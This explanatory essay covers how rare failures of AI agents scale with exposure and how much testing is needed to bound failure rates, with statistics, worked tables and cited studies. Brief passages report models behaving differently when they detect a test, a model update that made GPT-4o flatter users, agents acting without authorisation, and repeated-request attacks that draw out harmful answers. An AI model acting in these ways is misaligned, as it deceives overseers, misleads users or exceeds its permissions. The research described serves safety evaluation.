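# How rare failures of AI agents grow with the number of users, and what robustness to require before release

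## Rare failures, large user bases and the terms needed to discuss them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software, in conversation or in the physical world, rather than only producing text on request. Many agents work alongside people, who sometimes do things the agent's developers never thought to test. Suppose an agent and a person are playing a cooking video game together. They have to put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Halfway through, with a soup ready, the person stops moving, perhaps because the phone has rung.

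A sensible agent would wait a moment and then deliver the soup itself. To do this, it must remember how long its partner has stood still, because at any single instant a partner who has left the keyboard looks exactly like one who is thinking. An agent that has practised only with active partners may never have needed to remember this, and may stand by the pot until the game ends. A cold soup does little harm, but the same failure could matter more if the agent were a robot waiting for a colleague to lift the other end of a load, or software halfway through moving a company's records when the employee who answers its questions goes home.

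### From a long tail to a large user base

Knott, Carroll and colleagues used the absent partner as an example in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), a paper on how to test agents that share a task with a human. They argue briefly in the introduction that such cases matter. Many realistic domains have a long tail of many different unusual situations, each so rare that a developer could watch for a long time without seeing it. Trying the agent out with real people is therefore not enough, since no sample of a reasonable size is likely to include these situations. Once the developer releases the agent to a large enough user base, the chance that somebody eventually encounters one of them rises greatly. The consequences could be large, depending on how badly the agent fails and where people are using it.

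Even among millions of users, the chance that a given oddity turns up may stay small. The argument implies only that some oddity is likely to turn up, and the agent may still handle it well. The first step of the argument is also an empirical claim, which Knott and colleagues assert but do not measure. It seems right for conversation, office work and driving, but it would be wrong for a device with so few possible inputs that testers could try them all. The argument also includes no numbers, so it leaves open how rare a failure must be for tests to miss it and how many users it takes to expose it. Still, if the tail is real, a clean test record gives anyone deciding on a release only weak evidence about failures of this sort.

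Software engineers have faced a version of this problem for decades. As Knott and colleagues note, an incorrect program often gives the right output on the vast majority of inputs and fails on a few. Programmers usually address this with unit tests, which pair an awkward input with the output the program should give. Knott and colleagues applied the idea to agents in the cooking game. Their tests covered awkward situations, such as plates left all over the counters, and awkward partners, such as a beginner, a stubborn player, or one who has stopped playing. They acknowledged that such a list is never complete and that an agent with a perfect score may still fail in a situation nobody imagined.

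The agents they tested learned to play the game by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Agents now commonly run on language models, can take on ongoing responsibilities, and reach people through products as large as ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

### How often, how many times, how badly

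An edge case is a situation or a kind of human behaviour so unusual that ordinary testing is unlikely to include it. Behaviour that is rare in tests may still be common in everyday use. People often leave their keyboards, for example, but presumably less when they are being paid to take part in a study, and researchers have good reasons to discard the data when they do. Knott and colleagues recruited pairs of people online to play the game because they needed recordings from which to build artificial human partners. They then discarded games that had gone badly, using rules of thumb for whether both players were engaged. This is good practice, but it can remove games in which a player stepped away.

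Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably in edge cases and under changed conditions. Acceptable behavior is a lower bar than success, because in a shared task a bad enough partner can make any agent fail. In the cooking game, a partner can stop all soup from being served by standing at the serving counter. A developer who tested only against the worst possible partner would therefore learn very little. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a similar idea from aviation and car safety, that a robust system gets worse gradually rather than collapsing when conditions depart from normal. The paper counts tool timeouts, reordered database columns and reworded requests as such departures, but leaves out deliberate attacks.

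Reliability is the broader term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, and concludes that even leading agents remain unreliable enough to hamper their use in many contexts. An agent that regularly fails at routine work is unreliable, but ordinary testing will find those failures because they don't depend on edge cases.

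Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition of failure covers bad conduct as well as bad results, so an agent fails if it completes a task by taking an unauthorised action, but not if it notices a gap in its own reasoning and refers the question to a person. Sometimes the right behaviour is unclear. Knott and colleagues found a few such cases in their kitchen environment and left them out of the tests, which was reasonable for a first attempt, but users will still create such situations.

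Once a kind of failure is defined, its failure rate is the probability that one use of the agent ends in that failure. One use may mean a task, a conversation, a mile or an hour, and a rate is almost meaningless without its unit. For example, an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls (requests to other software) per task can have a tiny failure rate per call but a high one per task.

Exposure is the total number of uses across all users over a stated period. The number of users is only a rough guide to it, because one person may give an agent a single task a week and another may give it fifty. OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to a Chinese news item, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of Codex, which began as a tool for programmers,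 found that more than a tenth of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. The number of active users had grown more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. When exposure grows like this, the expected number of failures grows with it, even if the failure rate stays the same. Exposure is also needed to calculate a failure rate from incident reports, but Pan and colleagues complain that it is rarely recorded.

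Severity is how much harm a failure does when it happens, regardless of how often it happens. Rabanser and colleagues score harm only over the runs in which an agent broke a rule, because a long series of harmless runs would otherwise dilute the one that did damage.

The severity of a failure depends a good deal on where people use the agent, who they are, what permissions they have given it and what human checks stand between an action and its effects. The agent that was moving company records when its user went home would probably do no worse than leave the job half-finished if it could only copy files. If it could also delete the originals and treated silence as consent, the same misreading of its absent user could destroy the company's records.

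*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some evidence of what settings look like in practice. It examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in about 73% of the calls, and no more than 0.8% of the actions looked impossible to undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications, and the company could see only part of its customers' systems, so the percentages are uncertain. If they are roughly right, most failures of these agents happen where somebody has a chance to catch or undo them. Customers could change that by loosening the agents' permissions, without any change in the agents themselves.

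### What an average score leaves out

Developers usually summarise an agent's performance as an average, such as the share of tasks it completes or, for an agent that learns by trial and error, its mean reward, where reward is the score it is trained to increase. An average helps show how well an agent does its ordinary work, but it is nearly useless for finding rare failures. For example, an agent that wiped a customer's files once in every hundred thousand tasks and did everything else flawlessly would have a success rate of 99.999%. Another agent that never wiped files but got one date format wrong in every hundred tasks would score lower, at 99%.

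In that example, the average success rate gives the wiped files and the wrong date the same weight, since each is one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues object to this, and add that an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Users can learn not to give the first agent the tasks it fails, but they cannot avoid the second agent's failures this way. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety failures out of the overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise score well.

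Averaging harm, with each failure weighted by its severity, would work better than averaging successes, because a catastrophe with a large enough weight would dominate the average however rare it was. But this only helps if the catastrophe occurs in the sample. A test of a thousand tasks will most likely contain no wiped files, and no system of weights can make up for a failure that nobody has observed. Knott and colleagues described this difficulty when they wrote that average reward does not reveal low-probability failures.

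Averages across users have a similar weakness. Anthropic noted that most actions in its own data were low-risk and reversible, but that the headline figures could still obscure the few deployments that combined high risk with high autonomy.

### Why tests never quite match use

Tests are too small, and at least some of the situations they sample are the wrong ones, because people behave differently once they have an agent to work with. Knott and colleagues concluded that nobody can know in advance how an agent will perform across the situations it will meet after release, since the release itself changes those situations.

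*Performative Prediction* (2020) gave a formal account of predictions that alter what they predict, with traffic forecasts among its examples. A more recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes how an app that names the fastest route can make its own prediction wrong when drivers follow the advice and fill the road. The app may have been accurate on every journey in its test data, but all of those journeys took place before anyone followed its advice.

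With agents, the most visible change is in how closely people watch. Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, which suggests that they were not simply getting careless. Anthropic's interpretation is that they stop checking every step and start stepping in when something looks wrong. It is also possible that people who stay for 750 sessions were more trusting from the start, in which case some of the difference may reflect who remains rather than what they learned. Either way, a trial with newcomers would test the agent under more step-by-step supervision than it later gets.

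The tasks change as well. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first months of 2026. The number of users grew fastest outside software development, the field for which OpenAI had designed the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people also use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Tests that accurately reflected the first month's users would therefore be out of date fairly soon.

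Other mismatches come from the way developers build tests. Many tests use a second program to play the user, and these simulated users tend to be too cooperative. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) lists some of what they leave out: people who ask for services that do not exist, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete sentences. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) adds three criticisms of the tests that AI companies run before a release. The tests cover too few kinds of use. They rely on prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, so their failure rates don't match those in actual use. Models also sometimes detect that they are in a test and behave differently.

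Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, including Micah Carroll, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, also have evidence that its strong conclusion can be taken too far. They forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave by giving it the opening parts of real conversations with earlier models. Changes in what users wrote caused some error, but the largest errors came mainly from imperfect imitation of the model's environment, including its tools, and engineers can hope to improve that imitation. This is encouraging for a product that is already in wide use and gets a new model every few months. It applies much less to the first release of a new kind of agent, when there are no earlier conversations to use, and the study left out conversations from Codex, where users hand over longer work.

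Even if a test set perfectly imitated real use, it would still be much smaller. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in public use process billions a day.

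## Probability theory: how failures grow with the number of uses

Tests cover thousands of tasks, while real use covers billions. How much this difference matters depends on the failure rate. Let p be the failure rate per task and N the number of tasks, or exposure. Each task adds p to the expected number of failures, so the expected total is Np, even if failures tend to occur together.

A single task goes well with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of another, all N of them go well with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), so this chance is approximately 1 − e^(−Np).

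If each use fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is close to Np when Np is well below 1, but the approximation becomes poor as Np approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and puts the chance of at least one harmful output a day at about 1. The expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. There would be no harmful outputs on 37% of days and two or more on 26%. The paper's broader point that rare failures matter at scale still holds, because the same model would produce about a thousand harmful outputs a day at a billion queries a day.

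### Ten million users

Suppose an agent has ten million users who each give it five tasks a day, and it fails in some particular way once in a million tasks. If the developer tests it on 10,000 tasks before release, Np is 0.01, so the test has about a 1% chance of showing the failure. After release, users give the agent 50 million tasks a day, and it fails this way about 50 times a day, or 18,250 times a year. The first failure will more likely than not come within 20 minutes of release.

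A much smaller user base would also expose the failure, though not as quickly:

| Users | Tasks in a year | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one failure in the year | Each user's own chance of a failure in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 | 0.0018 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 182,500 | 0.18 | 17% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 million | 1.8 | 84% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 18 million | 18 | over 99.99% | 0.18% |
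| 10 million | 18 billion | 18,250 | practically 100% | 0.18% |

The claim that a risk scales with the number of users could refer to any of the last three columns. The expected number of failures grows in proportion to the number of users. The chance of at least one failure rises quickly and then levels off at 1. Going from 10,000 users to ten million therefore multiplies the expected number of failures by a thousand but barely changes the chance of at least one. Each user's own risk stays at about 0.18% a year, regardless of how many users there are.

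Which column matters depends on the harm and on who is using the figures. Somebody deciding whether to use the agent can reasonably look at the 0.18%, while a company that has to compensate its customers needs the 18,250. The chance of at least one failure is most useful for harms so bad that a single case is too many, which is why Jones and colleagues focus on it when they discuss high-stakes risks. It is nearly useless for minor failures such as a misformatted date, because a single case does little harm.

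As the number of users grows, each person's risk stays constant if failures hurt the person who gave the agent the task, but not if they hurt bystanders. For example, a pedestrian faces more risk as driverless cars multiply, even if each car is as safe as before.

### Some users run more risk than others

The calculations so far assume that every task has the same failure rate. Jones and colleagues instead give each query its own rate, which they call its elicitation probability. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of (1 − p_i) over all queries, where p_i is the rate for query i. If all the rates are small, this is again about 1 − e^(−expected number of failures), so the totals for the user base hardly change.

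The same number of failures can be spread very differently among users. Suppose the failure only arises in one specialised kind of work, which one user in a thousand does, and that the agent fails on one in a thousand of those users' tasks. The overall rate is still one in a million and the yearly total is still 18,250. But all the failures now fall on 10,000 people, each with an 84% chance of at least one a year, while the other 9.99 million face no risk. The average risk of 0.18% is far too low for the first group and too high for the second. If the developer had recruited its testers only from users who don't do this work, it would have missed the failure however long it tested.

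### Situations nobody has seen yet

The formulas also require a value for p, which nobody can supply for an edge case that nobody has thought of. Statisticians can still estimate what share of real use consists of situations that have not come up yet.

The method, called the Good-Turing estimate, comes from *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953). Good credited the main formula to Alan Turing. In Good's setting, if someone catches N animals at random and n1 species appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately n1/N.

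The number of kinds of situation seen exactly once in N tasks, divided by N, estimates the total share of future tasks that will be of a kind not yet seen, even when the number of kinds is unknown. A kind that makes up a fraction q of all tasks appears exactly once with probability Nq(1 − q)^(N−1). It never appears with probability (1 − q)^N, and in that case it adds q to the unseen share, so on average it contributes q(1 − q)^N. If q is small, this is almost the same as q(1 − q)^(N−1), which is the chance of appearing exactly once divided by N. Adding these contributions over all the rare kinds gives the estimate.

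*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to software testing. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software many semi-random inputs to try to crash it, on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the code had each been taken by exactly one input. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 divided by 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, which gives a chance of about 8 in ten million. The fuzzer had not found a crash. Böhme counted any crash as a new kind of result, so the chance that the next input would cause one was at most the chance that it would produce something new.

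The same arithmetic applies to an agent. Suppose the developer in the running example sorts its 10,000 test tasks into kinds of situation and finds 200 kinds that contain only one task. About 2% of real tasks, or a million a day, will then be of kinds that the test didn't include. The agent may handle nearly all of these well, but if it fails on one in 20,000, that is still 50 failures a day.

One of several reasons to be careful with such a number is that it depends on what someone decides to count as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted readings from wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78. The share of readings in thinly covered kinds rose as a result, although the sensors and the people were the same. With an even finer division,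 about 95% of the readings fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each kind by the harm a failure there would do. This makes sense for an agent, but choosing the weights requires a further judgement.

The sample must also be random, as Good assumed. Test prompts usually aren't, because testers pick them for a reason. Böhme's fuzzer had a similar bias because it generated new inputs from promising ones. He accepted that his estimates covered only the inputs the fuzzer could generate. The estimates were generally accurate in his experiments. However, ten minutes into one run, a related method forecast that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, when it actually reached 83.3%.

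A more basic problem is that the Good-Turing estimate is too imprecise for rare failures. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error is about 0.61/N in the worst case. For N = 10,000 tasks, this means a typical error of up to 0.8 percentage points, which is tolerable for an unseen share of 2% but thousands of times larger than a failure rate of one in a million. Agents can also fail in familiar situations, for example by botching a routine task after completing it thousands of times. A developer who sorts tasks only by situation therefore gets no upper limit on failures. Böhme's limit worked because his tools recognised every crash and counted it separately.

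### When failures happen together

The expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether they are independent, but almost everything else about the count does. If failures in the running example are independent, the daily count would typically vary by chance by about seven in either direction from 50, and the worst day of the year would probably have a little over 70.

The failures could instead all come from a single rare fault that makes the agent fail once for every user on the same day. If the fault has a one-in-200,000 chance of occurring on any given day, the average is still 50 failures a day and each user's yearly risk is still 0.18%. But the chance of any failure in a given year falls from near certainty to 0.18%, and when the fault does occur, it causes ten million failures in a day.

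Correlated failures like these make it less likely that any failure occurs but make the worst day far worse, so the risk is hard to learn from experience. If the company ran this agent for ten years, it would have a 98% chance of seeing no failure. The agent's record would then look better than that of the agent with 50 failures a day, although both have the same average number of failures.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, prove a general version of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They use expected shortfall, a measure from finance of the average outcome over some worst fraction of cases. In their model, each agent's harm has an independent part and a part caused by a shock common to all agents. As the number of agents grows, the independent parts average out, leaving the common part.

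In the running example with 1,000 users, the worst 1% of days average 0.0005 failures per user, whether the failures are independent or come from a shared fault. With ten million users, that average drops to 0.000007 if the failures are independent but stays at 0.0005 if they come from a shared fault. A large user base therefore makes independent failures, but not shared ones, predictable enough for a company to budget for. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet measured how large the shared part is for real agents.

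Real faults usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that at first sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. A routine change to the distribution of traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. This figure is much higher than the share of requests because each user sends many. On Amazon's cloud service, which offered the same model, the error always affected less than 0.2% of requests. The correlation evidently came from the servers as much as from the model. A change to the model itself can also cause correlated failures, as when an update to GPT-4o in 2025 made it flatter its users.

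Shared faults can also reach across companies. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that over 80% of deployments depend on models from three providers. They see some protection in each provider running several families of models and in most application developers keeping a second provider in reserve. A reserve helps less when the main provider's model keeps answering but answers badly than when the service goes down, because somebody has to notice the bad answers before switching.

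It is also unclear how independently different models fail. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces its formal study to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that society can be worse off when decision-makers share a scoring rule than when they make independent, noisier judgements, even if the shared rule looks best to each of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links correlated outputs to shared components, which suggests that buying from several providers should reduce the correlation. But in the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this is true outside finance.

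Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that a claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Most models will get a hard question wrong even if they haven't influenced one another, so shared errors aren't always evidence of a monoculture. But the cause makes little difference to a company planning for its worst day. If every model fails in the same hard situation and that situation arises for everyone at once, the failures will happen together.

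Agents can even create a common shock among themselves. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that run on entirely different models and share no faults, but copy one another more when conditions are bad. This herding makes their failures rise and fall together, and using a variety of models does not prevent it.

### New users, and people who look for failures

New users often differ from earlier ones, as with the Codex users from outside software development, and the table above leaves out such differences. The overall failure rate is an average across groups of users, weighted by how many tasks each group brings, so it can change with the mix of users even if the agent stays the same.

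Suppose the agent's user base doubles to twenty million, and the agent fails once in 100,000 of the newcomers' tasks. The original users still suffer 50 failures a day, but the newcomers add 500, so the total rises elevenfold. Newcomers with simpler needs would lower the average failure rate, but they could never reduce the total number of failures. Jones and colleagues distinguish changes in how an agent is used from growth in the number of uses, since a test can miss a failure for either reason. They suggest that data from a trial release can partly correct for a difference in users, but not for later changes.

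Some people also look for failures on purpose. An ordinary user meets a one-in-a-million failure by accident, but someone looking for it can try thousands of variations of a request and share one that works. The failure rate is then no longer one in a million for the people who use that request. Repeating a request without changing it can also work. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small language models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when each request was repeated 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

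I would not read the whole increase as a matter of persistence.

The single answers came from a setting that always picks the most likely next word, while the repeated ones involved some randomness. An automatic grader decided which answers were harmful, and the at-least-one formula applies to its errors too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model gave no harmful answers. Still, someone who keeps repeating requests can clearly get harmful answers to more of them than a single test of each would suggest.

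The number of people searching for weaknesses probably grows faster than the user base, because a popular agent is a more attractive target. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker whose reward grows with the number of agents while the cost of developing the attack stays the same. If an attack costs a million dollars to develop and yields one dollar per user, the attacker would lose money on an agent with 1,000 users but make nine million dollars on one with ten million. Under these conditions p rises with N, so each user's own risk increases as others join. But Trout and colleagues observe that security researchers, rather than criminals, found most of the documented weaknesses in agent applications, and a developer can repair what they report.

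### Repair

The figure of 18,250 failures a year holds only if the developer leaves the fault unfixed all year. If the developer instead notices the first failure and takes ten days to fix the cause, the outcome depends on the number of users. With ten million users, the first failure comes after about half an hour on average, and about 500 more follow before the fix is ready. With 1,000 users, the first failure takes 200 days on average, and there will probably be no second one. A larger user base therefore reveals the fault much sooner, but more people are harmed before it is fixed.

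The delay is often longer than the repair itself, because somebody has to notice the failure first. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results. Users complain promptly about a deleted database, but they may not notice a subtly wrong figure in a report, in which case the failures continue at 50 a day.

Repair also gets slower over time, because common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. The Good-Turing estimate can be used to approximate the failure rate that remains. Suppose the developer records every failure for a year, finds 1,000 kinds that occurred exactly once, and then repairs every kind it has seen. If the repairs cause no new faults, the remaining failure rate is about 1,000 divided by 18.25 billion tasks, or one in 18 million, which still means two or three failures a day. Trout and colleagues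 see an advantage in developers rebuilding large parts of the technology every few months, since old weaknesses don't have time to build up. But a new model may have new faults, in which case the old model's failure record is only a partial guide to how the new one will fail.

Trout and colleagues also tried to measure whether failure rates are falling fast enough to offset growing use. They combined public incident reports, lawsuits and companies' disclosures into an index of AI incidents, and figures such as user numbers and spending into an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. The number of incidents thus nearly quadrupled over the period, while the number per unit of use fell by about 80%.

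The decline is encouraging, but the measure is rough. The incidents include banned accounts and reports of illegal content, and the number of these depends on how the model behaves, how people misuse it, and how hard the company looks. Leaving out any one source of data does not reverse the decline, but leaving out both the public incident reports and the lawsuits does, partly because the companies' figures for 2023 are incomplete. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and they attribute some of the improvement to users learning where the technology works.

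If the indices are roughly right, the rate per use fell by a little over half each year. It would have had to fall by 78% a year to keep incidents from rising while usage grew by 350% a year.

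## Statistical theory: how much testing it takes to show a low failure rate

The calculations so far used a known failure rate to predict the number of failures. Before a release, a developer instead wants to estimate the failure rate from a test result, and the best possible result is no failures.

Suppose an agent completes n independent test tasks without failing. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this result is about e^(−np), by the earlier formula. This chance is about 5% when np is 3, so an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would complete all n tasks less than 5% of the time. After n tasks without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

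The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. For 99% confidence, the 3 rises to 4.6. If the agent fails once during the test, the 3 rises to 4.7 for 95% confidence.

In the running example, 10,000 tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,300. At 50 million tasks a day, that result is consistent with up to 15,000 failures a day, although the true number is 50.

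| Highest failure rate to be shown | Clean test tasks needed | Time at 10,000 test tasks a day | Failures at that rate, with 50 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes | 500,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 50,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 5,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days | 50 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years | one every 2 days |
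| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 820 years | one every 20 days |

To be likely to pass the test, the agent also has to fail much less often than the rate its developer wants to show. If its true failure rate is one in a million tasks, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about one in 28 million.

People who supervise agents often rely on far smaller samples. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when an operator should let an agent act without approval, calculates that ten clean approvals are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The operator would need 29 clean approvals in a row to show a rate of 10% or less.

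### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone cannot establish failure rates as low as those at the bottom of the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software such as an aircraft's flight controls, using a requirement typical of aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of about 114 years to produce the first failure.

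Developers normally repair each fault that appears during a test, however, and a statistical model can extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

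A developer could use redundancy to reach a low failure rate, but would have to show that the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority output, so that it fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, yet the system would fail hundreds of times more often than independence implies. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A developer who has a second model check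 an agent's actions, and multiplies the two failure rates, also assumes that the failures are independent.

Some of these test requirements are easier to meet for AI agents than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies at once, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a software agent. At ten cents a task, 3 million test tasks would cost $300,000, which a large company can afford, but 3 billion would cost $300 million. Someone must also judge whether each task went well, which Butler and Finelli noted often takes longer than running the software. With millions of tasks, an automatic grader will usually do this. If the grader misses half of all failures, a test of n tasks with no detected failures supports an upper bound of only 6/n on the failure rate, rather than 3/n.

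Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Suppose a program has run for t0 hours without failing, and an observer who knew nothing about its failure rate λ beforehand treated all rates as equally plausible. By Bayes' theorem, each rate is now plausible in proportion to e^(−λt0), the chance that a program with that rate would have survived t0 hours. The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the possible rates, weighted by their plausibility, gives t0/(t0 + t). This equals one half when t equals t0, so however long the program has run without failure, the observer can expect only about even odds that it will run as long again.

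For an agent that has completed 10,000 test tasks without a failure, this means a 50% chance that it will complete the next 10,000 without one. Ten million users would give it that many tasks in 17 seconds. The chance of getting through the first day without a failure would be about one in 5,000.

These odds depend on the starting assumption that very high failure rates are as plausible as low ones, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. Under another common assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates, the chance of a second failure-free run of the same length rises to 71%. But the chance of a first day without failures would still be only 1.4%, because the users do so much more with the agent than the testers did.

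An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, after a program passes a 1,000-hour test, an observer gives it a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The observer had to give it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

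A developer's track record is only modest evidence that its next agent will be reliable. If its last five agents all met a demanding reliability target, and nobody knew anything else about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next agent a 6 in 7 chance of meeting that target. Even this estimate assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones in every way that matters.

### How far a driverless car must drive

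*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

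Kalra and Paddock did not expect a perfect record, so they also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if some crashes occurred:

| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
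| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The first two rows use 95% confidence. The third also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles.

Measuring a failure rate takes much more driving than a test with no failures, because there must be enough failures to count. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. For an agent that fails once in a million tasks, that would mean about 96 million test tasks, compared with 3 million for a test with no failures.

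Their figures are optimistic in one respect, because they treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, when it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. The testing times depend heavily on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take about 46 days and the 11 billion about five years. But putting that many cars on public roads is hardly a test before release, and other road users would share the risk. Evidence about deaths therefore has to come largely from cars already in service. Injuries and crashes are common enough for a modest fleet to measure, though a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate.

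### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know more about a car than how far it has driven. They may have simulation results, for example, or know that a simple backup system can stop the car. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can honestly supply one, and when a test has no failures, invented details in the prior can determine the result.

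Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

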